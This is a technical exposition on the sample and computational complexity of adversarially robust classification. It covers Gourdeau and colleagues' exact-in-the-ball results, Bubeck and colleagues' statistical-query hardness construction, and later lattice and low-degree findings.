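Gourdeau, Kanade, Kwiatkowska and Worrell compared the definitions in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*. Their inputs are strings of $n$ bits, and the adversary may flip up to $\rho$ of them, so $U(x)$ contains every string that differs from $x$ in at most $\rho$ places. A fixed rule $c$, the true concept, gives every string its right label, including strings that never occur in the data. The constant-in-the-ball error is the robust error of the previous sections, which compares $f(z)$ with $c(x)$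 for every $z\in U(x)$. The exact-in-the-ball error compares $f(z)$ with $c(z)$ instead:

$$\mathrm{err}^E_\rho(f,c)=\Pr_x[\exists z\in U(x): f(z)\neq c(z)].$$

If the true label never changes inside the perturbation set of any input that occurs, the two errors are equal. Otherwise, either can be larger.

Exact-in-the-ball error and constant-in-the-ball error can differ by as much as 1, as parity functions show. A parity function selects some of the bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, so flipping any selected bit changes the correct label. The true concept therefore has exact-in-the-ball error 0 but constant-in-the-ball error 1, even if the adversary can flip only one bit. When all strings are equally likely, a classifier that always outputs 0 has constant-in-the-ball error 1/2, so minimizing this error would favor that classifier over the true concept.

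The same thing happens less dramatically with monotone conjunctions, which are conjunctions without negated features. Suppose the true concept $c$ joins $k$ features and all strings are equally likely. All $k$ features are present with probability $2^{-k}$, and exactly one is missing with probability $k2^{-k}$. In both cases one flip changes the label, so the constant-in-the-ball error of $c$ against one flip is $(k+1)/2^k$. The classifier that always answers 0 has an error of only $2^{-k}$. For $k=3$, these errors are 1/2 and 1/8.

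To measure the constant-in-the-ball error on a test set, we need only the test labels and a way to search for bad alterations. For the exact-in-the-ball error, we also need the correct labels of the altered inputs, which ordinary data do not include. The learner lacks these labels too, which is why learning under the exact definition can require so many examples.

### Two dictators that no data can tell apart

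A dictator is a classifier that copies one bit of its input. Let $c_1$ copy the first bit and $c_2$ the second, and suppose these two bits are always equal in the data, while the others are fair coin flips. Then $c_1$ and $c_2$ agree on every input that occurs, so both have standard error 0 if either is the true concept, and a learner cannot tell which one it is from any number of examples.

Now let the adversary flip the first bit of an input. At the altered string $z$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ disagree, so any classifier $f$ differs from at least one of them there. This holds for every input, and therefore

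$$\mathrm{err}^E_1(f,c_1)+\mathrm{err}^E_1(f,c_2)\;\ge\;1.$$

If a coin toss decides which of the two is the true concept, every learner has an expected robust error of at least 1/2, however much data and computing time it has.

More generally, for any two concepts $c_1$ and $c_2$ and any $f$, $\mathrm{err}^E_\rho(c_1,c_2)$ is at most $\mathrm{err}^E_\rho(f,c_1)+\mathrm{err}^E_\rho(f,c_2)$, because $f$ cannot agree with both concepts at a point where they disagree. To prove that robust learning is hard, it is therefore enough to find two concepts that agree on the data but disagree at points an adversary can easily reach by perturbing it.

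Nearly every class contains such a pair. Gourdeau and colleagues call a class trivial if it has only one concept, or two that disagree on every input, so that one example is enough to learn it. They proved that no other class can be robustly learned from a polynomial number of examples for every distribution, even if an adversary can flip only one bit.

A non-trivial class has two concepts that agree on some string and disagree on another. If we change the first string into the second one bit at a time, at some step we move from a string $z$ on which the concepts agree to a neighbour $z'$ on which they disagree. If the data consist only of copies of $z$, no sample distinguishes the concepts, but flipping one bit of $z$ gives $z'$.

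The published proof gives every string a positive probability, which avoids the possible objection that a learner should not be judged on strings that never occur. Each bit that matters to either concept differs from $z$ with a probability $\eta$ that shrinks faster than $1/n^a$ for every constant $a$. Strings on which the concepts disagree can therefore occur, but a polynomial number of examples will almost certainly include none of them.

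### Monotone conjunctions and the log n threshold

Useful guarantees under this definition need an assumption about the distribution. For monotone conjunctions under the uniform distribution, where all strings are equally likely, Gourdeau and colleagues found that polynomially many examples are enough if the adversary's budget $\rho$ grows no faster than $\log n$, but not if it grows faster.

For the negative half, take two monotone conjunctions $c_1$ and $c_2$ of $2\rho$ features each, with no feature in common. A random string satisfies either one with probability only $2^{-2\rho}$. The probability that both label all $m$ training examples 0 is

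$$\left(1-2^{-2\rho}\right)^{2m},$$

which is at least 1/2 as long as $m$ is below about $0.35\cdot2^{2\rho}$. In that case the data don't favour either concept.

The adversary can separate them easily. With probability at least 1/2, a random string already has $\rho$ or more of the $2\rho$ features in $c_2$, and the adversary can switch on the rest. This makes $c_2$ answer 1 without touching the features of $c_1$, which almost always still answers 0. Hence

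$$\mathrm{err}^E_\rho(c_1,c_2)\;\ge\;\frac{1-2^{-2\rho}}{2}.$$

If a coin toss picks the true concept, the learner's expected robust error is at least about 1/4 whenever all the labels are 0. The labels are all 0 at least half the time, so the overall expected robust error is at least about 1/8.

With $n=1{,}024$ and $\rho=\log_2 n=10$, each conjunction has 20 features. By the finite-class formula, about 71,000 examples are enough to learn any monotone conjunction to 1% standard error with 99% confidence. But even after 363,000 examples, there is a 50% chance that both concepts label every example 0. A learner that predicts 0 everywhere has a standard error of about one in a million. Its exact-in-the-ball error is 59%, because the adversary can complete the true conjunction whenever at least 10 of its 20 features are present.

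The bound grows quickly with the budget, from about $4\times10^{11}$ examples at $\rho=20$ to more than $10^{59}$ at $\rho=100$. When $\rho=\log_2n$, the bound is $0.35\,n^2$, which is polynomial, but when $\rho=(\log_2n)^2$ it grows faster than any polynomial in $n$. The 2019 paper stated only that polynomially many examples are not enough. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) made the exponential dependence on $\rho$ explicit.

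The positive half uses the striking-out algorithm for conjunctions, starting from the $n$ features without their negations. The algorithm never removes a feature of the true concept, so its only possible mistake is to output 0 where the correct output is 1. Let $l$ be the number of features in the true concept.

If $l$ is small, positive examples are common enough for the algorithm to recover the concept exactly. A superfluous feature is missing from a random positive example half the time, so each example removes it with probability $2^{-(l+1)}$. With $2^{l+1}\ln(n/\delta)$ examples, the algorithm removes every superfluous feature with probability at least $1-\delta$. The output is then correct on every string, so an adversary cannot cause an error.

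If $l$ is large, the algorithm may never see a positive example, but the adversary can rarely produce one either. A typical string lacks about half of the $l$ features, which is more than the adversary can add if $l$ is well above $2\rho$. For nearly every input, the correct label and the algorithm's output are then both 0 throughout the ball.

For $n=1{,}024$ and $\rho=10$, suppose we want a robust error of at most 1%. A random string lacks 10 or fewer of 35 given features with probability 0.8%, so conjunctions of 35 or more features automatically meet this target. Shorter ones need at most $2^{35}\ln(102{,}400)$, or about $4\times10^{11}$, examples for 99% confidence. This is about a million times the lower bound, so although the two halves of the theorem agree on the threshold, they leave the number of examples needed very uncertain.

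The positive result also holds for log-Lipschitz distributions, under which flipping one bit changes the probability of a string by at most a constant factor. Features may be somewhat correlated under these distributions, but they cannot be exact copies of each other as they are in the dictator example.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had already studied monotone conjunctions under the exact definition, which they call error-region risk, in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018). They asked how much an adversary can increase the error of a classifier that already has some standard error. For any learning problem under the uniform distribution, a budget of order $\sqrt n$ is enough to raise the error from 1% to 50%. The threshold of Gourdeau and colleagues instead concerns the number of examples needed for robust learning, which a much weaker adversary can greatly increase.

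### Decision lists, parities and halfspaces

A $k$-decision list is a sequence of tests, each a conjunction of at most $k$ features or negated features. The first test that an input passes determines its label. Monotone conjunctions are a special case, so their lower bound also applies to $k$-decision lists. For an upper bound, Gourdeau and colleagues proved that for any fixed $k$, polynomially many examples are enough to learn $k$-decision lists robustly against $\log n$ flips under log-Lipschitz distributions.

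Their learner is an ordinary one that aims for a standard error much smaller than the robust error it must achieve. This works if a small region of disagreement stays small when we add every string within $\log n$ flips of it. The region where two decision lists disagree is a union of polynomially many pieces. Each piece consists of the strings that satisfy a list of clauses, and each clause is an "or" of at most $k$ literals. If many clauses share no variables with one another, the adversary cannot satisfy them all at once. If only a few do, fixing the values of their variables shortens every remaining clause, and the argument repeats with $k-1$.

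The bound is polynomial in $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted robust error, but its degree can be very high. For $k=2$ and the uniform distribution, the degree is of order 16,000. For lists without negations, it is of order 16. Gourdeau and colleagues ask whether a learner that took robustness into account directly would need fewer examples.

Parities are among the easiest functions to learn robustly under the exact definition, though they are the worst case under the constant definition. Under the uniform distribution, two different parity functions disagree on half of all strings. A learner that outputs a parity function with standard error below 1/2 has therefore found the true one, so its output is robust against any number of flips. Gourdeau's doctoral thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), shows that majority votes over an unknown set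 of bits can also be learned exactly, with on the order of $n\ln(n/\delta)$ examples.

Halfspaces over bits include monotone conjunctions and majority votes, so their threshold can't be above $\log n$. Whether polynomially many examples suffice at $\log n$ was still open in 2023. It was also open, more generally, whether every learner that needs polynomially many examples for standard learning is automatically robust to $\log n$ flips under the uniform distribution. All the classes that Gourdeau examined are consistent with a yes.

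### Asking for more labels

If the data don't contain the labels of altered inputs, the learner could request them through membership queries, which return the label of any string it chooses. With $n$ such queries, it can identify a monotone conjunction exactly. The all-ones string always has label 1, so the learner switches off one feature at a time and checks whether the label changes.

People may not be able to answer such questions. When Baum and Lang tried queries on handwritten characters in 1992, the generated images often looked meaningless to the people labelling them. Local membership queries therefore allow only strings close to a training example. In *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) proved that robustly learning conjunctions with negations remains exponentially hard even with these queries. Under the uniform distribution,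 a learner with $2^\rho$ examples and $2^{\rho-1}$ local queries still fails.

The proof fixes two separate sets of $2\rho$ bits. Each bit can appear plain or negated, so each set supports $2^{2\rho}$ conjunctions, and there are $2^{4\rho}$ pairs with one conjunction from each set. A string with label 0 rules out only one conjunction on each set, so it rules out at most $2^{2\rho+1}$ pairs. For $\rho=10$, if 1,024 examples and 512 queries all have label 0, at least 99.7% of the pairs are still possible. The argument does not work for monotone conjunctions, because each set of bits supports only one of them.

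A local equivalence query is much stronger. The learner submits a classifier and a training example. If the classifier matches the true concept on every string within $\lambda$ flips of the example, the query confirms this. Otherwise, it returns a string in that range where they differ. Learning for every distribution is still impossible if $\lambda<\rho$. Suppose the data contain only the all-zeros string, $c_1$ is the conjunction of the first $\rho$ features, and $c_2$ is the conjunction of the first $\rho+1$. Both equal 0 everywhere within $\lambda$ flips of that string, so the queries cannot distinguish them. But the adversary can switch on the first $\rho$ features, which makes $c_1$ equal 1 and $c_2$ equal 0.

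With $\lambda=\rho$, conjunctions become learnable for every distribution. About $(n+\ln(1/\delta))/\alpha$ examples are enough for the striking-out algorithm, which needs at most $2n$ more queries than examples. Every counterexample is a string with label 1 that removes at least one of the $2n$ features and negations.

For halfspaces with real-valued inputs, on the order of $n^3/\alpha$ examples suffice, but the number of queries can be infinite. Even on a line, the learner's threshold may always be slightly off from the true one, leaving another counterexample between them. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore limit the adversary's precision, so that a counterexample counts only if the two classifiers disagree everywhere within a distance $\tau$ of it. If the original and altered inputs lie within distance $B$ of the origin, $B^2/\tau^2$ queries per example are enough.

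They compare equivalence queries to adversarial training, which also looks for altered inputs that the current classifier gets wrong. But adversarial training usually reuses the original input's label, while an equivalence query depends on someone knowing the correct label of the altered input.

### Why the VC theorem still holds

The dictators over $n$ bits have VC dimension at most $\log_2 n$, so the VC theorem of Montasser and colleagues, which Hanneke and Shaeiri sharpened, makes them robustly learnable for every distribution under the constant definition. That definition requires very little in the dictator task. If robustness instead means agreement with the true concept, no learner can handle even two dictators.

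Suppose one input begins 00 and has label 0, another begins 11 and has label 1, and their other bits are the same. The adversary can turn either one into the same string beginning 01 with one flip, so under the constant definition no classifier has robust error below 1/2. Every dictator has robust error 1, since flipping the bit it copies changes its answer. The learner only has to do about as well as the best classifier in the class, so always answering 0 is better than required.

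The constant definition is more demanding in the realizable case, but it makes each training label the required answer for every string in the ball around that example. The learner of Montasser and colleagues relies on this when it treats each example as a whole ball of labelled points. It cannot do so under the exact definition, because the label of $x$ need not apply to its neighbours.

If the true label never changes within the adversary's reach, the definitions coincide and the VC theorem applies to both. The large gap in the number of examples needed therefore appears only when the data lie close to the boundary between the labels. The computational hardness proof in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* works under both definitions.

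### Which definition suits which task

The constant definition is the most commonly used, according to *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021). It fits tasks where the classes are far apart compared with how much the adversary can change an input. Gourdeau gives CIFAR-10 as an example, since a slight alteration does not turn a boat into a dog. Handwritten digits are less clear, because a small change to a 3 can make it an 8, and some digits could already be either a 1 or a 7. Still, the MNIST network of Schmidt and colleagues usually classified digits correctly under attack, so at that perturbation size, digits of different classes can rarely be altered into the same image.

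The exact definition fits tasks where a small change to the input can change the correct answer. If one ticked box on a form decides whether an applicant is eligible, a classifier's prediction should depend on that box, but under the constant definition this would count as an error.

The exact definition can also require correct answers on meaningless inputs. In the dictator example, the first two bits might record the same measurement twice, so a string in which they differ would not describe anything real. Gourdeau makes this point about duplicated features and suggests that it may be unfair to expect a classifier to do well on such strings. The dictator lemma is therefore less worrying in practice. The bound for monotone conjunctions is harder to dismiss, because under the uniform distribution the altered strings are as likely as the originals.

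## A task that is hard for statistical query algorithms

Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, robust learning can fail because no reasonable number of examples is enough. The first exponential separation uses the constant-in-the-ball definition and concerns computation time, not the number of examples. In a May 2018 paper, Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task where a number of examples proportional to $n$ is enough to identify a robust classifier. A trivial algorithm finds an accurate classifier for this task, but a statistical query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find a robust one.

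### Learning from averages

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query (SQ) model, in which an algorithm queries an oracle instead of seeing examples. For each query, the algorithm chooses a function $h$ that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every input. The oracle returns two numbers, one within $\tau$ of the average of $h$ over $D_0$ and the other within $\tau$ of its average over $D_1$, where $\tau$ is the tolerance. The algorithm may base each new function on the earlier answers and do unlimited computation between queries. For a lower bound, we let the oracle give the least helpful answers that the tolerance allows.

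Many familiar methods fit this description. The striking-out algorithm for conjunctions needs only the share of positive examples that lack each feature. Gradient descent adjusts each weight of a model by an average over the data, so it can use one query per weight. Nearest-neighbour classification doesn't fit, because it compares a new input with individual examples.

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, is a borderline case. Bubeck and colleagues count it as an SQ algorithm, but it updates the weights using a few examples at a time. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) points out that it can in principle exploit details of individual examples, so SQ bounds cannot rule out its success. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025), a survey of such lower bounds, says that even for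 ordinary gradient descent, SQ bounds show only that the standard analysis cannot succeed.

To simulate a query with real data, a learner averages $h$ over $N$ fresh examples. The standard deviation of this average is at most $1/(2\sqrt N)$, so about $1/\tau^2$ examples bring it within $\tau$ of the truth. An algorithm with $T$ queries therefore needs roughly $T/\tau^2$ examples. For 1,000 queries at $\tau=0.01$, this is 10 million. At $\tau=2^{-50}$, a single query needs about $10^{30}$ examples. A lower bound at this tolerance therefore applies even to algorithms that receive far more accurate averages than any real data set could provide.

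### Two distributions that look Gaussian

Averages barely help tell two distributions apart if nearly all averages are the same under both. Bubeck and colleagues start with two distributions on the line that share many moments with the standard Gaussian. The $l$-th moment of a distribution is the average of $t^l$ for $t$ drawn from it. If two distributions have the same first $l$ moments, every polynomial of degree up to $l$ has the same average under both.

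The Hermite polynomials $H_1,H_2,\dots$ provide such distributions. By a classical result on numerical integration, some distribution on the $m$ zeros of $H_m(t/\sqrt2)$ has the same first $2m-1$ moments as the standard Gaussian. (Here $m$ counts points on the line, not examples.) For $m=2$, the points are −1 and +1, each with probability 1/2. For $m=3$, they are 0 with probability 2/3 and $\pm\sqrt3$ with probability 1/6 each. The odd moments are all zero, and the even ones start as follows:

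| Moment | Gaussian | Two points | Three points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4th | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 6th | 15 | 1 | 9 |

The two sets of points interleave, since −1.73, −1, 0, 1 and 1.73 belong alternately to the second and the first. This happens for every $m$, because the zeros of $H_m$ are exactly the places where $H_{m+1}$ has its peaks and troughs. The points also stay at least a distance of order $1/\sqrt m$ apart. To prove this, Bubeck and colleagues multiply $H_{m+1}$ by $e^{-t^2/2}$, which gives a function $F$ that satisfies

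$$F''+(2m+3-t^2)\,F=0.$$

This is the equation of an oscillation whose frequency never exceeds $\sqrt{2m+3}$. The distance from a zero to the next peak is therefore at least a quarter of the period at that frequency, or $\pi/(2\sqrt{2m+3})$. A similar comparison bounds the distance from the peak to the next zero.

The last step is to move the points slightly inwards, which keeps the variance at 1, and replace each one with a narrow Gaussian of standard deviation $1/m$. This smoothing preserves the matched moments. Let $A$ be the smoothed distribution on $m$ points and $B$ the one on $m+1$ points. For $m=50$, both match 99 moments of the Gaussian. Near the centre, neighbouring points of $A$ and $B$ are about 0.22 apart, while each narrow Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.02. Anyone who could see $t$ could tell $A$ from $B$ with an error rate of roughly one in ten million.

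### Hiding the pair in a subspace

The simplest version of the task has one hidden direction, a unit vector $u$ in $n$ dimensions. An input's coordinate along $u$ is drawn from $A$ if its label is 0 and from $B$ if its label is 1. In all perpendicular directions, the input is ordinary Gaussian noise. The data therefore form thin parallel layers whose labels alternate. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart used layers of this kind in 2017 to prove SQ bounds for learning mixtures of Gaussians.

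The layers are only about $1/\sqrt m$ apart, so a small push is enough to move an input from one to the next. To make the task robustly solvable at a larger radius, Bubeck and colleagues use $k$ perpendicular hidden directions. All $k$ hidden coordinates come independently from $A$ for label 0, or from $B$ for label 1. For almost every input, at least 90% of the hidden coordinates lie close to the points of the right distribution. An input with label 0 and an input with label 1 then differ by order $1/\sqrt m$ in at least 80% of these coordinates, so the distance between them is at least of order

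$$\sqrt{k\cdot\frac1m}=\sqrt{\frac km}.$$

A classifier that uses the hidden directions can assign every point to the nearer of the two groups, so it is robust to perturbations of this order.

The learner is not given the directions. They span one of exponentially many candidate subspaces, any two of which are nearly perpendicular. High-dimensional space can contain this many because the inner product of two random unit vectors is typically only about $1/\sqrt n$. The logarithm of the number of candidates is at most of order $n$, so by the sample bound for finite families, RERM needs only on the order of $n$ examples. But it would have to search through exponentially many subspaces.

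### Why queries reveal so little

The lower bound compares the data with a standard Gaussian $G$ in $n$ dimensions. For one label, the density for hidden subspace $U$ can be written as $G(x)(1+g_U(x))$. The average of a query $h$ then differs from its Gaussian average by $\mathbb E_G[h\,g_U]$. If this difference is at most $\tau$, the oracle may return the Gaussian average, which provides no information about $U$ because it is the same for every $U$.

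How many subspaces can a single query rule out? Suppose the difference exceeds $\tau$ for $N$ of them. We add up these $N$ differences and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Since $h$ is at most 1,

$$N\tau\;\le\;\mathbb E_G\Big[h\sum_U g_U\Big]\;\le\;\Big(\sum_{U,V}\chi(U,V)\Big)^{1/2},\qquad \chi(U,V)=\mathbb E_G[g_Ug_V].$$

The quantity $\chi(U,V)$ is the pairwise correlation of the two distributions. If it is at most $\chi_{\text{same}}$ when $U=V$ and at most $\chi_{\text{diff}}$ otherwise, squaring both sides gives

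$$N\;\le\;\frac{\chi_{\text{same}}}{\tau^2-\chi_{\text{diff}}}$$

whenever $\tau^2$ is larger than $\chi_{\text{diff}}$. The difference can also be below $-\tau$, and there are two labels, so one query rules out at most four times this many subspaces.

The matched moments make $\chi_{\text{diff}}$ tiny. With a single hidden direction, we can expand $g_u$ in Hermite polynomials of the coordinate along $u$. All terms below order $2m$ vanish because the moments match. For two directions $u$ and $v$, the terms of order $l$ contribute in proportion to $(u\cdot v)^l$, and therefore

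$$|\chi(u,v)|\;\le\;|u\cdot v|^{2m}\,\chi_{\text{same}}.$$

For $n=10{,}000$ and $m=50$, there are at least $10^{43}$ directions whose pairwise inner products are at most 0.2 in absolute value. Here $\chi_{\text{same}}$ is about 5 and $\chi_{\text{diff}}$ is below $10^{-69}$. At a tolerance of $10^{-10}$, one query rules out at most about $2\times10^{21}$ directions, so after $10^{18}$ queries the learner has ruled out at most 0.02% of them. For all the others, every answer may be exactly what it would be if the data for both labels were standard Gaussian.

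The learner must then output a classifier $f$, whose values are 0 and 1, so $f$ can count as one more query. For nearly every hidden direction, the averages of $f$ over $D_0$ and $D_1$ are both within $\tau$ of its Gaussian average. The two averages then differ by at most $2\tau$, so the standard error of $f$ is at least $1/2-\tau$, and the learner cannot find even an accurate classifier in this version of the task.

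By contrast, about 10,000 examples would be enough to identify a good classifier among the $10^{43}$ candidates with 99% confidence, if the learner could try them all.

With $k$ hidden directions, the Hermite calculation is less tidy. Bubeck and colleagues use a Taylor expansion instead and find that $\chi_{\text{same}}$ is at most $m^{O(k)}$ and $\chi_{\text{diff}}$ at most $m^{O(k)}n^{-\Omega(m)}$. For a family of $|\mathcal U|$ subspaces, the number of queries must therefore be at least of order

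$$\frac{|\mathcal U|\left(\tau^2-m^{O(k)}n^{-\Omega(m)}\right)}{m^{O(k)}}.$$

This bound is useful as long as $k\log m$ is well below $m\log n$. If $m=n^{\Theta(\gamma)}$ for a small constant $\gamma$, then $k$ can be close to that limit, which gives a robust radius $\sqrt{k/m}$ of order $\sqrt{1/\gamma}$. The learner needs $2^{n^{\Omega(1)}}$ queries, even at a tolerance as small as $2^{-n^{\Omega(\gamma)}}$.

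The radius can thus be any constant, though the tolerance becomes coarser as the radius grows. Bubeck and colleagues increase the radius to almost $\sqrt{\log n}$, with a still coarser tolerance. That radius is still small compared with the length of a typical input, about $\sqrt n$. They ask how large the radius must be before some fast algorithm can find a classifier that is robust at radius 1.

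The theorem describes growth as $n$ increases and gives little information at practical sizes. Its proof requires the overlap between subspaces to be at most $n^{-0.49}$, so the logarithm of their number grows no faster than about $n^{0.02}$. At $n=10{,}000$, $n^{0.02}$ is only 1.2. The example with $10^{43}$ directions works because it allows a larger overlap and has only one hidden direction.

### The label coordinate

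So far the task is hard to learn, whether accurately or robustly. To make accurate learning easy, Bubeck and colleagues add one coordinate to the input, equal to 0 if the label is 0 and to a small number $\rho$ if the label is 1. A threshold at $\rho/2$ on this coordinate has standard error zero. Logistic regression or a linear support vector machine can then separate the labels in polynomial time.

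Let $\rho=0.01$ in the example with one hidden direction. A typical input has length 100, so the label coordinate changes the input by one part in ten thousand. The threshold classifier is still always right if the adversary can move an input by at most 0.004. An adversary that can move an input by 0.01 can swap the two values of the label coordinate, making the classifier wrong on every input, so its robust error is 1.

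No other classifier that the learner can find does much better than chance. The adversary can set the label coordinate to 0 for every input, so a classifier $f$ outputs $f(0,y)$, which depends only on the remaining coordinates $y$. The robust error of $f$ is therefore at least the standard error of $f(0,\cdot)$ on the original task, which is close to 1/2 after $10^{18}$ queries. The label coordinate does not make the queries more informative, because the oracle already reports the two labels separately. A classifier built from the hidden direction could ignore the label coordinate, and its robust error at a radius of 0.01 would be only about one in a million.

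The theorem covers every radius above $\rho$, but a radius of $\rho/2$ is enough for the attack, because the adversary can then move both values of the label coordinate to $\rho/2$. Since $\rho$ can be any small constant, robust learning can be hard even for very small perturbations, although a classifier exists that withstands much larger ones.

A similar result holds for an adversary that can shift every coordinate by a small amount. Bubeck and colleagues multiply the input by a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all −1 or +1, so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones. The first column of this matrix, in its usual form, is all ones, so the label coordinate becomes a shift of $\rho$ in every new coordinate. The shift is too small to detect in a single coordinate, which has typical size $\sqrt n$, but averaging all the coordinates recovers it exactly.

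The separation comes from combining a cue that is easy to learn but fragile with a hidden pattern that is robust but hard to learn. How far it applies to real algorithms depends on whether the hidden pattern is also hard to learn for algorithms that inspect individual examples.

### Lattice reduction

Bubeck and colleagues believed that their task was hard for all polynomial-time algorithms, not just statistical query (SQ) algorithms. In 2018 they wrote that polynomial-time algorithms were known for very few problems with exponential SQ hardness, all of which involved linear equations over finite fields. The standard example is learning a parity function, which adds a hidden subset of the input bits modulo 2. Statistical queries reveal almost nothing about which bits are in the subset, but each labelled example gives a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves these equations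 quickly. Their own task uses real numbers, so they thought a polynomial-time algorithm for it would be "a remarkable breakthrough in SQ theory".

The claim about finite fields no longer holds. In June 2021 Song and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm that learns functions of the form $\cos(2\pi\omega\,w\cdot x)$, with an unknown unit vector $w$ and Gaussian inputs, from only $n+1$ examples. Earlier bounds had shown that such functions are hard for SQ algorithms to learn, even without label noise. The new algorithm uses LLL, a lattice basis reduction method that Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász published in 1982.

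In December 2021 two groups independently applied LLL to hidden directions. They were Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, and Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*. The simplest case has infinitely thin, equally spaced layers. Each example $z_i$ then satisfies $u\cdot z_i=a x_i$, where the spacing $a$ is known and $x_i$ is an unknown integer. Any $n+1$ vectors in $n$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so the learner can compute numbers $\lambda_i$, not all zero, with $\sum_i\lambda_iz_i=0$. Taking the inner product with $u$ gives

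$$\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\lambda_i x_i=0.$$

The equation no longer contains the direction $u$, and its only unknowns are the integers $x_i$. The coefficients $\lambda_i$ are real numbers with no special pattern, so other integers of moderate size are very unlikely to satisfy the equation to thousands of decimal places. LLL finds integer solutions at most exponentially larger than the smallest one. At high enough precision, the only such solutions are multiples of the true one. Once the learner has the $x_i$, it can find $u$ by solving linear equations.

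The layers in the 2018 task lie at the zeros of Hermite polynomials, so they are not equally spaced. Diakonikolas and Kane's algorithm still applies, because it works for any moderate number of known positions. Without the smoothing, it would find a single hidden direction in polynomial time from $2n$ examples.

The smoothing makes the layers far too thick for this attack. When the layers have any thickness, the equation for the integers holds only approximately. LLL may return integers exponentially larger than the true ones, and among so many candidates some will fit an approximate equation by chance. Diakonikolas and Kane reduce this problem by using $2n$ examples, which give $n$ equations at once. Even when the layers are equally spaced, their algorithm still requires a thickness of at most about $2^{-n}$, ignoring constants. For $n=10{,}000$ this is about $10^{-3000}$. The layers in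 the example above are 0.02 thick, and in the general construction the thickness $1/m$ shrinks only polynomially. Zadik and colleagues also note that their method fails on layers of non-negligible thickness and does not contradict the SQ bounds for such layers.

The lower bound also needs the smoothing. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that with infinitely thin layers, $\chi_{\text{same}}$ is infinite and the bound on $N$ is trivial. $\chi_{\text{same}}$ grows roughly in inverse proportion to the layers' thickness, so the bound remains useful until they are exponentially thin. LLL starts to work for equally spaced layers at roughly that thickness. The 2021 algorithms therefore disprove the general claim that SQ-hard problems over the real numbers have no fast algorithms, but they do not solve the 2018 task.

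### Whether noise is enough

After 2021, a natural argument was that only brittle algebraic methods outperform restricted models such as SQ. Gaussian elimination and LLL both depend on exact relations in the data, which a little noise destroys. On this view, SQ lower bounds are still good evidence of real hardness for noisy problems such as the smoothed task.

The most precise version of this argument concerns low-degree tests, which compute a polynomial of limited degree from the data. Wein explains that, under suitable conditions, lower bounds for these tests and for SQ algorithms are equivalent. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins conjectured that if low-degree tests fail on a sufficiently symmetric problem, then no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a noisy version of it. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a related conjecture about slower algorithms, and *The Polynomial-Time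 Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted the polynomial-time version.

Mao constructs random graphs in which every small set of edges is distributed exactly like independent coin flips, so low-degree tests cannot distinguish them from graphs whose edges are all independent. But an algorithm can recognize the graphs by computing the rank of a suitable matrix, in time proportional to the input size, even after a small constant fraction of the edges have been replaced at random. The construction also extends to Gaussian data with Gaussian noise. So even when a problem is noisy and symmetric, a lower bound for low-degree tests is not by itself evidence against all fast algorithms.

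Mao's graphs come from error-correcting codes, but these tests can also fail on more natural problems. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) studies data in which a small share of the points lie on a hidden line or at a single point. The data's low-degree moments match those of a distribution with no such structure, but a simple, noise-tolerant algorithm finds the structure by looking for a few points that are almost linearly dependent. Jia and Vijayaraghavan conjecture that the problem is also hard for SQ algorithms. If they are right, SQ bounds would give the wrong answer on a noisy, real-valued problem.

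Their algorithm does not carry over to the 2018 task, where each example is ordinary Gaussian noise in all but $k$ of the $n$ directions, so a small set of examples is almost never close to linearly dependent. Jia and Vijayaraghavan contrast their problem with the search for a single hidden non-Gaussian direction, which researchers still believe to be hard. The obvious algorithm for that search estimates the lowest-order moments that differ from those of a Gaussian. With $m=50$ these are the moments of order 100, and in 10,000 dimensions the algorithm would need roughly $10^{400}$ examples. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, this was essentially the best known method for the general problem.

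Wein reports that SQ bounds overstate how much data fast algorithms need for some problems with hidden structure. But the bounds seem reliable for the coarser question of whether a learning problem needs more than polynomially many examples, which is closer to what matters here. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) still uses the method of hiding a moment-matching distribution in a subspace to prove new SQ bounds.

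The best evidence that noisy layers are hard to detect applies to all fast algorithms, not just those in a restricted model. *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) studied equally spaced layers whose thickness is polynomially small. It proved that a fast algorithm for telling such data from a standard Gaussian would yield a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems that underlie much of modern cryptography. The result also covers many hidden directions, and the paper presents it as an answer to a question Bubeck and colleagues left open. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) removed the need for a quantum algorithm in this argument.

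The original theorem requires layers no further apart than about $1/\sqrt n$, whereas the 2018 task has a wider spacing of about $1/\sqrt m$. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends hardness to spacings that wide, under a stronger assumption about how long the lattice problems take. The positions of the layers still differ, because Bubeck and colleagues place them at Hermite zeros to match the moments exactly. The lattice results therefore make it plausible that the 2018 task is hard for every fast algorithm, but they do not prove it.

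## Hard tasks built from cryptography

The lower bound in the previous section covers only statistical query algorithms. Bounds against every efficient algorithm can be based on several cryptographic assumptions, which are unproven but which people have tried to break for decades. Cryptography also provides trapdoors, which are secret information that makes an otherwise intractable problem easy, as a key does for a cipher. In most of the tasks below, a robust classifier with the secret built in is fast, but a learner would have to discover the secret from examples.

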